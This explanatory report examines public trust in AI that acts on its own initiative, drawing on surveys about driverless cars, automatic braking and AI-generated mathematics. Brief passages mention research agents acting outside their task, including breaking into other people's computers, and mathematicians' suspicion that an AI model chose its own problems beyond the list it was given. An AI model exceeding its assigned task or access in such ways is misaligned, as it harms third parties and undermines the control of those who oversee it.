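# Public trust in AI that acts on its own initiative, and why it differs between driving, mathematics and other fields

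## What trust, autonomy and initiative mean, and how acceptance is measured

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) varies with the task. Most Americans accept AI for forecasting the weather, but most want it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Trust may also vary with whether the AI acts without being asked. A chatbot waits for a question, whereas an automatic braking system stops the car without asking the driver. Researchers have mostly studied these two differences separately. Opinion surveys compare fields such as driving, mathematics and medicine, while experiments on systems that act unasked tend to cover a single task.

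Acceptance of AI differs widely between fields. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked a national sample of 5,023 adults how much of a role AI should play in ten areas. The table shows the answers as percentages, ordered from the most accepted area to the least.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
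| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Developing new medicines | 31 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Providing mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 | 18 |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
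| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 | 15 |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 | 16 |

In total, 74% of respondents accept a big or small role for AI in weather forecasting and 70% in financial crime, against 19% in matchmaking and 11% in advice about faith. No area has more than 35% in the "big role" column, so even at the top of the table, about half of those who accept AI accept it only in a small role. Pew asked only half of the sample about each area, so neighbouring rows may come from different people. The four-point gap between weather and financial crime therefore means little, but a gap of fifty points is large enough to matter.

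In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) find people fairly open to AI for heavy data analysis but not for personal matters. This divide fits the two ends of the table better than the middle. For example, 60% want AI kept out of governing the country, which is hardly a personal matter. Answers vary with education for some uses of AI but not others. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% saw a role for AI in developing medicines, against 52% of those with a high school diploma or less, but majorities at every level of education ruled AI out of matchmaking.

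### One cancelled flight

An airline cancels a traveller's evening flight while she is in a meeting. The AI assistant on her phone can read her email and calendar and has her card details. Its response can differ in two ways that people tend not to distinguish when they talk about "autonomous AI".

Autonomy is carrying out steps without a person approving each one. Suppose the traveller sees the cancellation and types "get me home tonight", and the assistant compares flights, buys a seat and saves the boarding pass without checking with her again. The assistant has acted with a lot of autonomy but no initiative, because she asked for the flight. Initiative is starting an action that nobody specifically requested. The assistant takes the initiative if it detects the airline's email and starts looking for seats before she knows there is a problem. It can do this with very little autonomy if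 it then waits for her to decide.

How far a system goes unprompted is its intervention depth. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, a paper on AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps), distinguish three levels. An agent that prepares gathers or organises material without presenting it or changing anything, so that a list of later flights sits ready in case the traveller wants it. An agent that suggests puts an option in front of her for review. An agent that executes acts without her further confirmation, and she comes out of the meeting owning a ticket. The levels differ most in what a mistake costs. If she had already decided to stay the night, the unread list has cost her nothing and the ticket several hundred dollars. (The list isn't quite free either: to make it, the assistant had to read her mail.)

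Oh and colleagues use "intervention depth" to describe both what an agent does and what its user lets it do, and they treat the user's permission as an outward sign of trust. Their example is a software developer who lets an agent edit test code by itself but reviews its changes to the application. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too after a run of errors, trust has probably fallen. An agent can also do more or less than its user wants. In a small user study in the same paper, a single such mismatch was enough to reduce trust sharply, even though the result was correct.

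They also distinguish three things that can prompt an agent to look for work: a user's ongoing request, an outside event, or a review that the agent runs by itself. The cancellation is an outside event. If an assistant instead went through next month's calendar at midnight and moved a flight because the connection looked tight, no outside event would have prompted it, and the traveller would presumably want a fuller explanation.

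They call this proactivity, and define it as behaviour that anticipates a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request" and is intended to address them. Initiative is a broader term because it doesn't assume that the action is meant to benefit the user, and the public may not assume so either. Perceived purpose is what people believe an action is for and whom they believe it serves. The traveller will judge her new ticket differently if she suspects that the assistant chose the airline because it pays the assistant's maker a commission.

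Now suppose that months ago she ticked a box allowing the AI to rebook her, for up to $300, if an airline cancelled her flight. This is a standing authorisation, meaning permission given in advance for a class of actions. The AI still starts the booking without a request from her, but it now has her permission.

Trust is confidence in a system and willingness to rely on it. Oh and colleagues define it almost identically, and take five components of trust from older research: understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith. A person can have some of these without the others. The traveller may be sure that the assistant knows the timetables better than she does and still find it unpredictable. Acceptance is the judgment that a use of AI is permissible or welcome, which a person can make without trusting the system. She may think it fine for airlines to offer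 such assistants but never let one use her own card. Research that includes autonomous weapons has found that people can support technologies they do not trust.

Her reaction may also have little to do with how good the booking is. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better, as when she would rather take the flight a desk clerk picks. Self-threat is the feeling that an event calls one's own competence or independence into question, and a seasoned traveller may feel it when her phone fixes the trip before she can. Legitimacy can mean that people regard an actor as entitled to act (the descriptive sense) or that the actor is entitled to act (the normative sense). A poll can establish legitimacy only in the descriptive sense, so its result does not by itself give the assistant a right to spend her money.

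### What "a role for AI" leaves open

Pew asked people whether AI should play a role in a given field, but not whether it should act on its own initiative there. Of the 70% who wanted AI to play a part in searching for fraud in benefits claims, some may have pictured a program that an investigator runs on a suspicious file, while others may have pictured one that checks every claim each night and stops payments when it finds a pattern that suggests fraud. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would accept AI that acts unasked.

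Other questions in the same survey come somewhat closer. While 73% would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks, only 13% would let it assist a lot, and 61% wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives. Pew also asked whether people thought they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Only 13% thought so, 54% did not, and 33% were unsure. In August 2024, 63% had said no, and the net shift since then has been entirely to "not sure". These answers are about delegation, which makes them evidence on autonomy. They don't show whether people accept initiative, because someone can hand over a decision and still expect to be the one who raises it.

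Surveys in Britain have the same gap and raise a further difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reported a survey of over 4,000 adults in November 2022. The second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and a shorter list of eight uses. Respondents rated how beneficial they found each use and, separately, how much it concerned them.

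Facial recognition in policing was most widely seen as beneficial, by 91% of people, followed by assessing cancer risk from a scan, at 86%. The share was 63% for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, 55% for robotic care assistants, 47% for assessing welfare eligibility, 45% for driverless cars and 36% for mental health chatbots. Concern was highest for driverless cars (75%), mental health chatbots (63%) and welfare eligibility (59%), but 39% were also concerned about facial recognition, so many people must have seen both a benefit and a danger in it. Opinion can vary widely within a field. The share who saw a benefit was 50 percentage points higher for cancer scans than for mental health chatbots, although both belong to medicine.

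Another difficulty is that these uses differ in autonomy as well as field. A program that assesses a scan produces a result for somebody else to act on, while a driverless car does the whole job. 86% of respondents see a benefit in the first and 45% in the second, but we can't tell from the survey how much of that gap is due to the field and how much to the machine's autonomy. The Ada Lovelace Institute told all respondents at the outset that AI systems can sometimes act "autonomously, that is without human direction", so that statement cannot explain any difference in the answers.

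Between the two waves, perceived benefit stayed about level for most uses while concern rose, notably for welfare eligibility, from 44% to 59%. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses covered in both waves in the first wave, and for three in the second. The institute calls such comparisons indicative only, because it surveyed different people each time and added Northern Ireland in the second wave.

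Survey questions about AI in general are an even less direct measure of trust in AI that acts on its own initiative. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while AI agents and driverless cars were each named by fewer than one person in 200. People who tell pollsters that AI worries them are therefore seldom thinking of agents or driverless cars.

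### Surveys, vignettes and behaviour

An opinion survey can show how common a view is if its sample resembles the population. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, but much research on AI attitudes does not use random sampling. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that only 18% of 112 studies used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. It found that 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

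Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In Britain, 91% called facial recognition in policing beneficial, while in the United States 61% gave AI any role in identifying suspects. These surveys differ in their questions as well as their countries, and a person can see a tool's benefits and still not want the police to have it. Some opinions were almost certainly formed during the interview. Only 18% of the British respondents had heard of AI for assessing welfare eligibility, yet 59% expressed concern about it. Such first reactions are genuine, but they probably change more easily than views formed from experience.

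Even a sound survey question can produce a misleading headline. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. More concerned than excited were 52%, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. Leaving out the last group would make the public seem more united than it is. The phrase "growing concern" can also mislead, because almost all of the increase happened in one jump. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, reached 52% by the summer of 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since.

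Vignette experiments can isolate the cause of a reaction, which a survey that asks everyone the same questions cannot do. People read short scenarios that researchers vary at random, and say how they would react. Half might read that the assistant proposed a new flight, and half that it bought one. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average reactions too large to be luck must come from the changed words. Pew's 2025 survey also used short scenarios, but did not vary their details. It found that 41% would feel worse about a helpful customer service experience if they learned the agent was a chatbot, and 71% would view a candidate less favourably if they learned the candidate had used AI to write a speech. The two scenarios differ in nearly everything, so the gap between these figures cannot be traced to any one detail.

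The weakness of vignettes is that readers face no real consequences, such as a missed flight or a bill. Readers also make their own assumptions about the assistant. On learning that it bought the ticket unasked, some will infer that it must be very capable and others that it must be reckless, so the measured effect mixes these guesses with the reaction to initiative itself. A result about flights also can't be assumed to hold in other fields. To find out whether initiative bothers people more in medicine than in travel, researchers would have to vary both the field and the initiative in the same study, and three fields with three intervention depths already require nine versions of the story.

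Observing behaviour shows what people do when their choices have real consequences. Researchers can record whether drivers switch off a braking feature, or whether office workers keep the edits that an agent made overnight. But use does not prove approval, since people use plenty of software because their employer installed it. Nor does support for a use of AI show that a person intends to use it, as Dreksler and colleagues warn. Survey researchers have also asked fairly little about behaviour. In the 189 public opinion studies that the review draws on, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or think about AI and 7% concerned what they do.

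Pew's surveys show that the public can use AI more without becoming less concerned about it. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 (Pew changed the wording in between), while the share more concerned than excited barely moved. The usage figures are self-reported, which makes them weaker evidence than usage logs, but they come from a national sample. In the February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Younger adults use chatbots more than older adults do, yet 48% of those under 30 expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

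One item in that survey covers a mild form of initiative, the AI summaries that search engines now place above the results whether or not the person searching wants them. Sixty percent of adults said they read these summaries at least sometimes, and 10% were not sure whether they did. The 60% figure does not distinguish readers who welcome the summaries from those who just start at the top of the page.

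## Self-driving cars and automatic braking

A driverless taxi has a lot of autonomy but no initiative, because a passenger orders each trip, while an automatic emergency brake acts without being asked. Most American drivers are afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but most want automatic emergency braking.

### Fear and trust in surveys

In three US surveys from the first half of 2026, about a quarter of respondents said they would be comfortable in a driverless car. In Pew's February survey, 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable and 71% uncomfortable (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, puts the comfortable share at 24.7% of 8,567 adults. The market research firm J.D. Power surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April and found that fewer than one in four would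 be comfortable (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

The trend is less clear. AAA, the American motorists' association, asks drivers each year about riding in a fully self-driving car. In January 2025, 61% were afraid, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the fall may be no more than chance. Earlier results varied much more. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported a share of 78%. The share later rose from 63% to 71% in a year, which AAA attributed to well-publicised accidents, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars*. It then dropped to 55% and rebounded to 68% in 2023, as CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports. A jump of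 thirteen points in one year is too big for sampling error, and the cars can hardly have become that much worse, so the answers probably follow the news.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, is a better guide to the long run. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 licensed drivers a year from a randomly recruited panel, used the same definitions throughout, and showed them a video about the levels of automation before asking questions. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays in charge. At Level 4, it drives itself under some conditions, and at Level 5, anywhere at any time. Over the six years, drivers' trust in Level 2 cars to avoid a crash rose, while their trust in Level 4 and 5 cars fell. They also grew less comfortable with the idea of a Level 5 taxi but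 more comfortable with a Level 5 train.

The foundation had answers from 316 drivers near both the start and the end of the period. Of those who first preferred a Level 5 car, 57% later preferred a lower level, and about half of those who first preferred Level 0 or Level 1 later preferred a higher one. These drivers are not a representative sample. Slightly inconsistent answers would also produce some of this shift toward the middle, since anyone who starts at Level 5 can only move down.

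Understanding self-driving technology better does not seem to make people more confident in it. JD Power found that 58% of vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024, but its index of comfort with self-driving vehicles was 39 out of 100 in both years. Trust also depends heavily on what the vehicle carries. 54% of owners expressed high trust in a self-driving vehicle for picking up food, compared with 31% for transporting children, where a failure would be far more serious.

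A newer survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade, looks more favorable. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 55% are open to using a robotaxi, or driverless taxi. But 18% of Cox's respondents claimed to have used one already, against 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in Batur and Pendyala's. Robotaxi companies have expanded since the spring, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Cox may have reached unusually adventurous people, or some respondents may have counted a ride in something other than a robotaxi.

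People worry about the economic effects of driverless cars as well as crashes. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. About 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs, and about 46% expected a wider income gap. People with more education and income were more willing to ride in the cars but also more likely to expect these harms, so willingness to ride doesn't necessarily mean believing the technology is good for the country.

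### Does riding change minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with it. Bishop found that 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had never done so. Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were only somewhat comfortable, and found 72% among those who had ridden in one and 21% among those who hadn't.

But these people chose to ride, and younger and more educated people were more likely to do so. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The share was 12.8% among those aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those aged 65 and over. Younger and more educated people are also more comfortable with driverless cars, so riders would be more comfortable than others even if riding had no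 effect on comfort.

Riders tend to say that the ride made them more trusting. In Cox's survey, 83% of them said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). A small J.D. Power study from 2023 is more informative because it separates riders who gained trust from riders who already had it. During the ride, 47% gained trust and 51% kept a trust that was already high, as CBT News' *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers still uneasy about robotaxis* reports. Nationally, only 20% of consumers were comfortable with companies testing such cars on nearby roads. So riding probably does build trust, but people who already trust the cars are probably also more likely to ride. Neither study shows how a ride would affect people who would refuse to take one.

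Some evidence suggests that living among self-driving cars raises trust in them, even among people who haven't ridden in one. JD Power (2024) found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident in the technology, against 20% of the general population without robotaxi experience. Teslarati (2024) gives the sample as 3,773 respondents plus 773 residents of cities with a robotaxi service. Looking at non-riders avoids the bias of counting only people who chose to ride, but the companies chose which cities to serve, and people in San Francisco or Phoenix may already have been keener on new technology. A proper test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of doubters and survey the whole group before and after, including those who declined the ride.

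### The crash record

The fullest safety record comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

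Waymo calculated these figures itself, from crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator. Its human baseline comes from police-recorded crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Because many minor crashes never reach the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the injury rate for its cars would still be roughly three quarters below the human rate. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, and it counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

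The comparison has limits, some of which Waymo points out. Police records and robotaxi reports define a crash differently, so they can't be matched perfectly. Deaths aren't listed separately, and American traffic kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles, so Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to establish its own death rate. The gains also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the baseline. For front-to-rear collisions the difference was smaller, 88 compared with 169, and a careful car can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

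Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million miles, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed analysis of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. However, Hawkins (2026) notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Crash rates also leave out bad driving that hurts nobody. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety mentions robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses and through active police scenes, and suspects that such stories have shaped public opinion.

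Waymo's good record does not show that other companies' driverless cars are safe. The advocacy group SAVE-US counts at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's Robotaxi service, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. That is at least 17.5 crashes per million miles, but the rate is not comparable to Waymo's 0.67, which covers only crashes with injuries.

On this evidence, Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. Public opinion has hardly changed in response. Even in Austin, where people can see the cars every day, only 36% of those polled for SAVE-US thought autonomous vehicles were safe.

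### How safe is safe enough?

A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver may still not be safe enough for most people. Marketplace reports that 64% of people in Cox's survey who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted robotaxis to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Cox did not say how much safer that was.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the reasons. One is that most people think they drive better than average. If a self-driving car has 20% fewer crashes than the average driver, someone who believes they have 40% fewer will conclude that the car would put them in more danger. They will be right if their belief about their own driving is correct. Most people could well be safer than the mean, because drunk and reckless drivers cause so many crashes. But most people can't be safer than the median driver,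 and many must be overrating themselves.

The other reason is algorithm aversion. YouGov asked 1,002 Americans which taxi they would choose if price and convenience were the same, and 78% picked the one with a human driver. Overconfidence in their own driving can't explain that choice, because taxi passengers don't drive. The choice could still reflect concern for drivers' jobs or doubts about the car's actual safety, so the survey doesn't measure algorithm aversion alone.

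If people refuse a car that is 20% safer than human drivers until it is 80% safer, some will die in crashes that it would have avoided. But there are two arguments for asking for more than 20%. A software fault can recur across a whole fleet, unlike one driver's mistakes. And a passenger who has only the manufacturer's word for the 20% might sensibly want a margin. Neither argument establishes how much safer the car should be, but the second gets weaker as independent evidence accumulates.

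*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys about a car that must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars programmed to make that sacrifice, but preferred for themselves a car that always put its passengers first. They also disliked the idea of the government requiring the sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it.

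The researchers concluded that a rule meant to save lives could lead to more deaths if it put people off buying safer cars. It's unclear how reliable this conclusion is, because the participants were online volunteers imagining a purchase, and real driving seldom involves a choice between two certain sets of deaths. Still, the experiments show a real conflict of interest between the passenger, who buys the car, and the pedestrian, who doesn't.

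### People outside the car

Most surveys focus on robotaxi passengers, who chose the trip and can weigh its risk against the convenience. Pedestrians face risk from the same cars without having chosen it or getting a ride.

Researchers who have asked people about both riding in a self-driving car and being near one have found similar levels of comfort. Batur and Pendyala found that 22.0% were comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, slightly fewer than would ride in one alone. With heavier vehicles, there is a larger gap between wanting the benefit and being willing to be nearby. Automated transport of goods scored highest in the JD Power study, at 46 points out of 100, but only 16% of owners were comfortable sharing the road with a fully automated semi-truck.

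Yanni India News' *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 2,023 adults commissioned by the road safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. In the survey, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would ease their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, so its choice of questions is not neutral. But Batur and Pendyala, who have no such campaign, found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in a driverless car wanted this as much as people who had not. Riding in one seems to make people more trusting without convincing them that the company should decide how the technology is used.

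Pedestrians may well gain as much from self-driving cars as passengers do. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 it estimates human drivers would have had. That is a strong reason for a city to admit the cars, but it doesn't mean that pedestrians have agreed to them. Pedestrians depend on regulators to protect their interests, and the regulators need companies to tell them what happened.

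### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but also hit her. It stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging the woman about twenty feet underneath it.

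A human driver might not have avoided the first impact either, but the dragging was different, and Cruise left it out when it described the accident to reporters. California's Department of Motor Vehicles complained that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

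The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Within days Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

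National surveys don't show that the public turned against driverless cars as a result. The share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars went from 68% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, and J.D. Power's index rose from 37 to 39. Cruise's cars came off the road because the company lost the trust of the officials who could remove them. A software update could correct the car's mistake, but it could do little to restore those officials' confidence in the company's reports.

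### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to watch for a vehicle or person ahead. If a crash looks imminent and the driver doesn't respond, it applies the brakes. This is the deepest level of intervention an AI can make on its own initiative, and the driver may not realise why the car braked until it has stopped.

Yet automatic emergency braking is at the bottom of the scale of automation levels. It belongs in Level 0, which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety defines as a vehicle that provides only "warnings and momentary assistance". The levels measure autonomy, or how much of the driving a car takes over, rather than initiative, or whether it acts unasked. When drivers tell the foundation that they distrust Level 5, they are objecting to a car that does all the driving, which doesn't show that they object to cars that act unasked.

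In the AAA survey that found about six in ten drivers afraid of self-driving cars, 64% wanted automatic emergency braking, as Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports. Behaviour points the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, inspected about a thousand cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service and published the results in 2017. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping systems were on in only 51%. (In later observations most lane systems were on too.)

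So owners were more willing to tolerate automatic emergency braking than a lane system that beeps or nudges the wheel, probably because lane systems are wrong, or seem to be, more often. A lane system may intervene several times in one journey when the driver knows what he is doing, whereas an emergency brake may go a year without acting. Some owners may also have had automatic braking on only because many cars turn it back on at every start, or because they had never opened the settings menu.

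Other features also suggest that people don't object to unrequested action in itself. In J.D. Power's 2026 study of car technology, the features that satisfied owners most included smart ignition, which starts and stops the car based on what the driver does, and climate control that adjusts itself, according to AutoSpies' *Cadillac And Hyundai Lead The Way* (2026). Owners rated hands-free driving systems below systems that require hands on the wheel. These ratings fit a pattern described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025): people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities and to doubt AI that replaces human judgment. Automatic braking takes control for a second or two, when there is no time to ask the driver, and then returns control to the driver.

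The purpose of automatic braking is also easy to see, unless the car brakes for no reason. In 2022 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation after 278 complaints that Honda cars had braked with nothing in the way. A false stop also endangers the driver behind, who didn't buy the system. Failing to brake can be just as serious. Two Fords using the BlueCruise driver assistance system were in crashes in 2024 that killed three people, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked beforehand, according to Yanni India News. Drivers who have come to expect the car to intervene may watch the road less carefully.

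For now, buyers can usually turn automatic braking off. In 2024 the regulator issued a rule requiring it in all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The brake must respond to pedestrians, but the rule doesn't require it to respond to cyclists or motorcyclists. The rule also bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to disable the brake, except in police vehicles. The carmakers' main association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. If the rule takes effect as written, the government will give the brake its standing authorisation on behalf of everyone on the road, and drivers who object will have to buy a used car.

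## AI that chooses and proves mathematical results

Mathematics looks like an easy place to let AI act on its own initiative, because people can check a proof before using it, unlike a car's decision to brake, and a wrong proof seldom hurts anybody. No pollster appears to have asked whether the public agrees, and Pew's list of ten areas left mathematics out. The views on record come from mathematicians, many of whom are angry.

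### Public trust in AI and in other science

The closest evidence about the public comes from a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers filed their plan before collecting data. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned members of a nationally representative US panel to read three short texts, either all about AI advances or all about other scientific advances. Each set covered linguistics, medicine and personal relationships. After each text, participants rated their trust in the advance on a five-point scale. The experiment ran in March and April 2024, and the 1,491 people in the analysis trusted the AI advances less in all three fields.

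| Field | AI text | Non-AI text | Trust in the AI text compared with the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistics | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, still in preclinical studies | 0.23 lower |
| Personal relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 lower |

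A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is small in medicine and very large in relationships.

Participants also rated how well they understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and how excited it made them. Differences in these four ratings accounted for about 90% of the trust gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in linguistics. Excitement was the largest factor in medicine, perceived benefit in relationships and fear in linguistics. But participants gave these ratings alongside their trust rating, so the study can't show that excitement leads to trust, since people may get excited about advances they already trust.

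The two sets of texts also differ in ways other than whether they involve AI. A reader can believe a finding about oxytocin and distrust a commercial chatbot that offers romance without distrusting AI in general. Likewise, the small gap in medicine may be due to that one cancer algorithm rather than to medicine as a whole.

The experiment shows very little about mathematics. None of its texts was about mathematics, and a text about GPT-4's language abilities is a poor substitute for one about a proof. Nikolova and Angrisani also did not vary whether the AI acted on request. Other research finds that people trust algorithms more for tasks they regard as objective, so trust in AI may be relatively high in mathematics, but this is a guess.

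### Choosing, searching and publishing

Mathematical research involves choosing a problem, searching for a proof and publishing it. An AI could take the initiative at any of these stages. Even if it searches for a proof largely on its own, people may still choose the problem and decide whether to publish.

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the company's staff heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that two of the seven had been solved. They set AI agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. About 88 hours later, after exchanging 2.7 million messages, the agents had a solution for Navier–Stokes. On this account, the agents had a great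 deal of autonomy while solving the problem but took no initiative in choosing it or announcing the result, both of which people did.

A month later, OpenAI released hundreds more results and said it had given its model a list of problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, reports that several mathematicians doubted this and suspected that the model sets its own problems. Some of the questions were so specific, or the answers so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought to ask them. OpenAI did not reply to Scientific American on this point.

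If they are right, the AI has begun to choose what mathematics to do, though the choice alone has little effect on other people. An AI that picks its own problem uses its owner's computing time (research agents that act outside their task, for instance by breaking into other people's computers, are an exception). Publishing takes up everyone else's attention, but OpenAI did the publishing in both cases. The complaints about publication are therefore complaints about a company. They don't show how mathematicians would feel about an AI that posted its own papers, although mathematicians would probably dislike that too.

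### How Lean checks a proof

Unlike passengers in a driverless car, mathematicians can check an AI's work without trusting the AI. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or AI systems write out theorems and proofs in full detail. Its kernel, a small program, checks whether each step follows logically from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's main library defines a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The proof goes as follows.

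1. Let a and b be even. By the definition, there are whole numbers k and m with a = k + k and b = m + m.
2. Therefore a + b = (k + k) + (m + m).
3. This equals (k + m) + (k + m), because the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Both of these rules are already theorems in the library.
4. So a + b is some whole number added to itself, which is what the definition of "even" demands.

If the author had written (k + m) + (k − m) in the third step, no rule would justify the equality and the proof would fail. An author may mark a gap with the word "sorry" and carry on, but a finished proof must have no gaps. Once a proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a chatbot wrote it. The reader still has to trust the kernel and the axioms, but these are the same for every proof and many people have examined them.

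Until recently, formalising proofs was too laborious for most research. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI reports that its AI did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate rests on a rough guess of 800 hours a page, and the comparison is between human working time and the clock time of a very large computer system. Still, the AI must have saved a huge amount of work, and some mathematicians now wait for the check before they publish. According to the weblog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic made three results on fluid equations public in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

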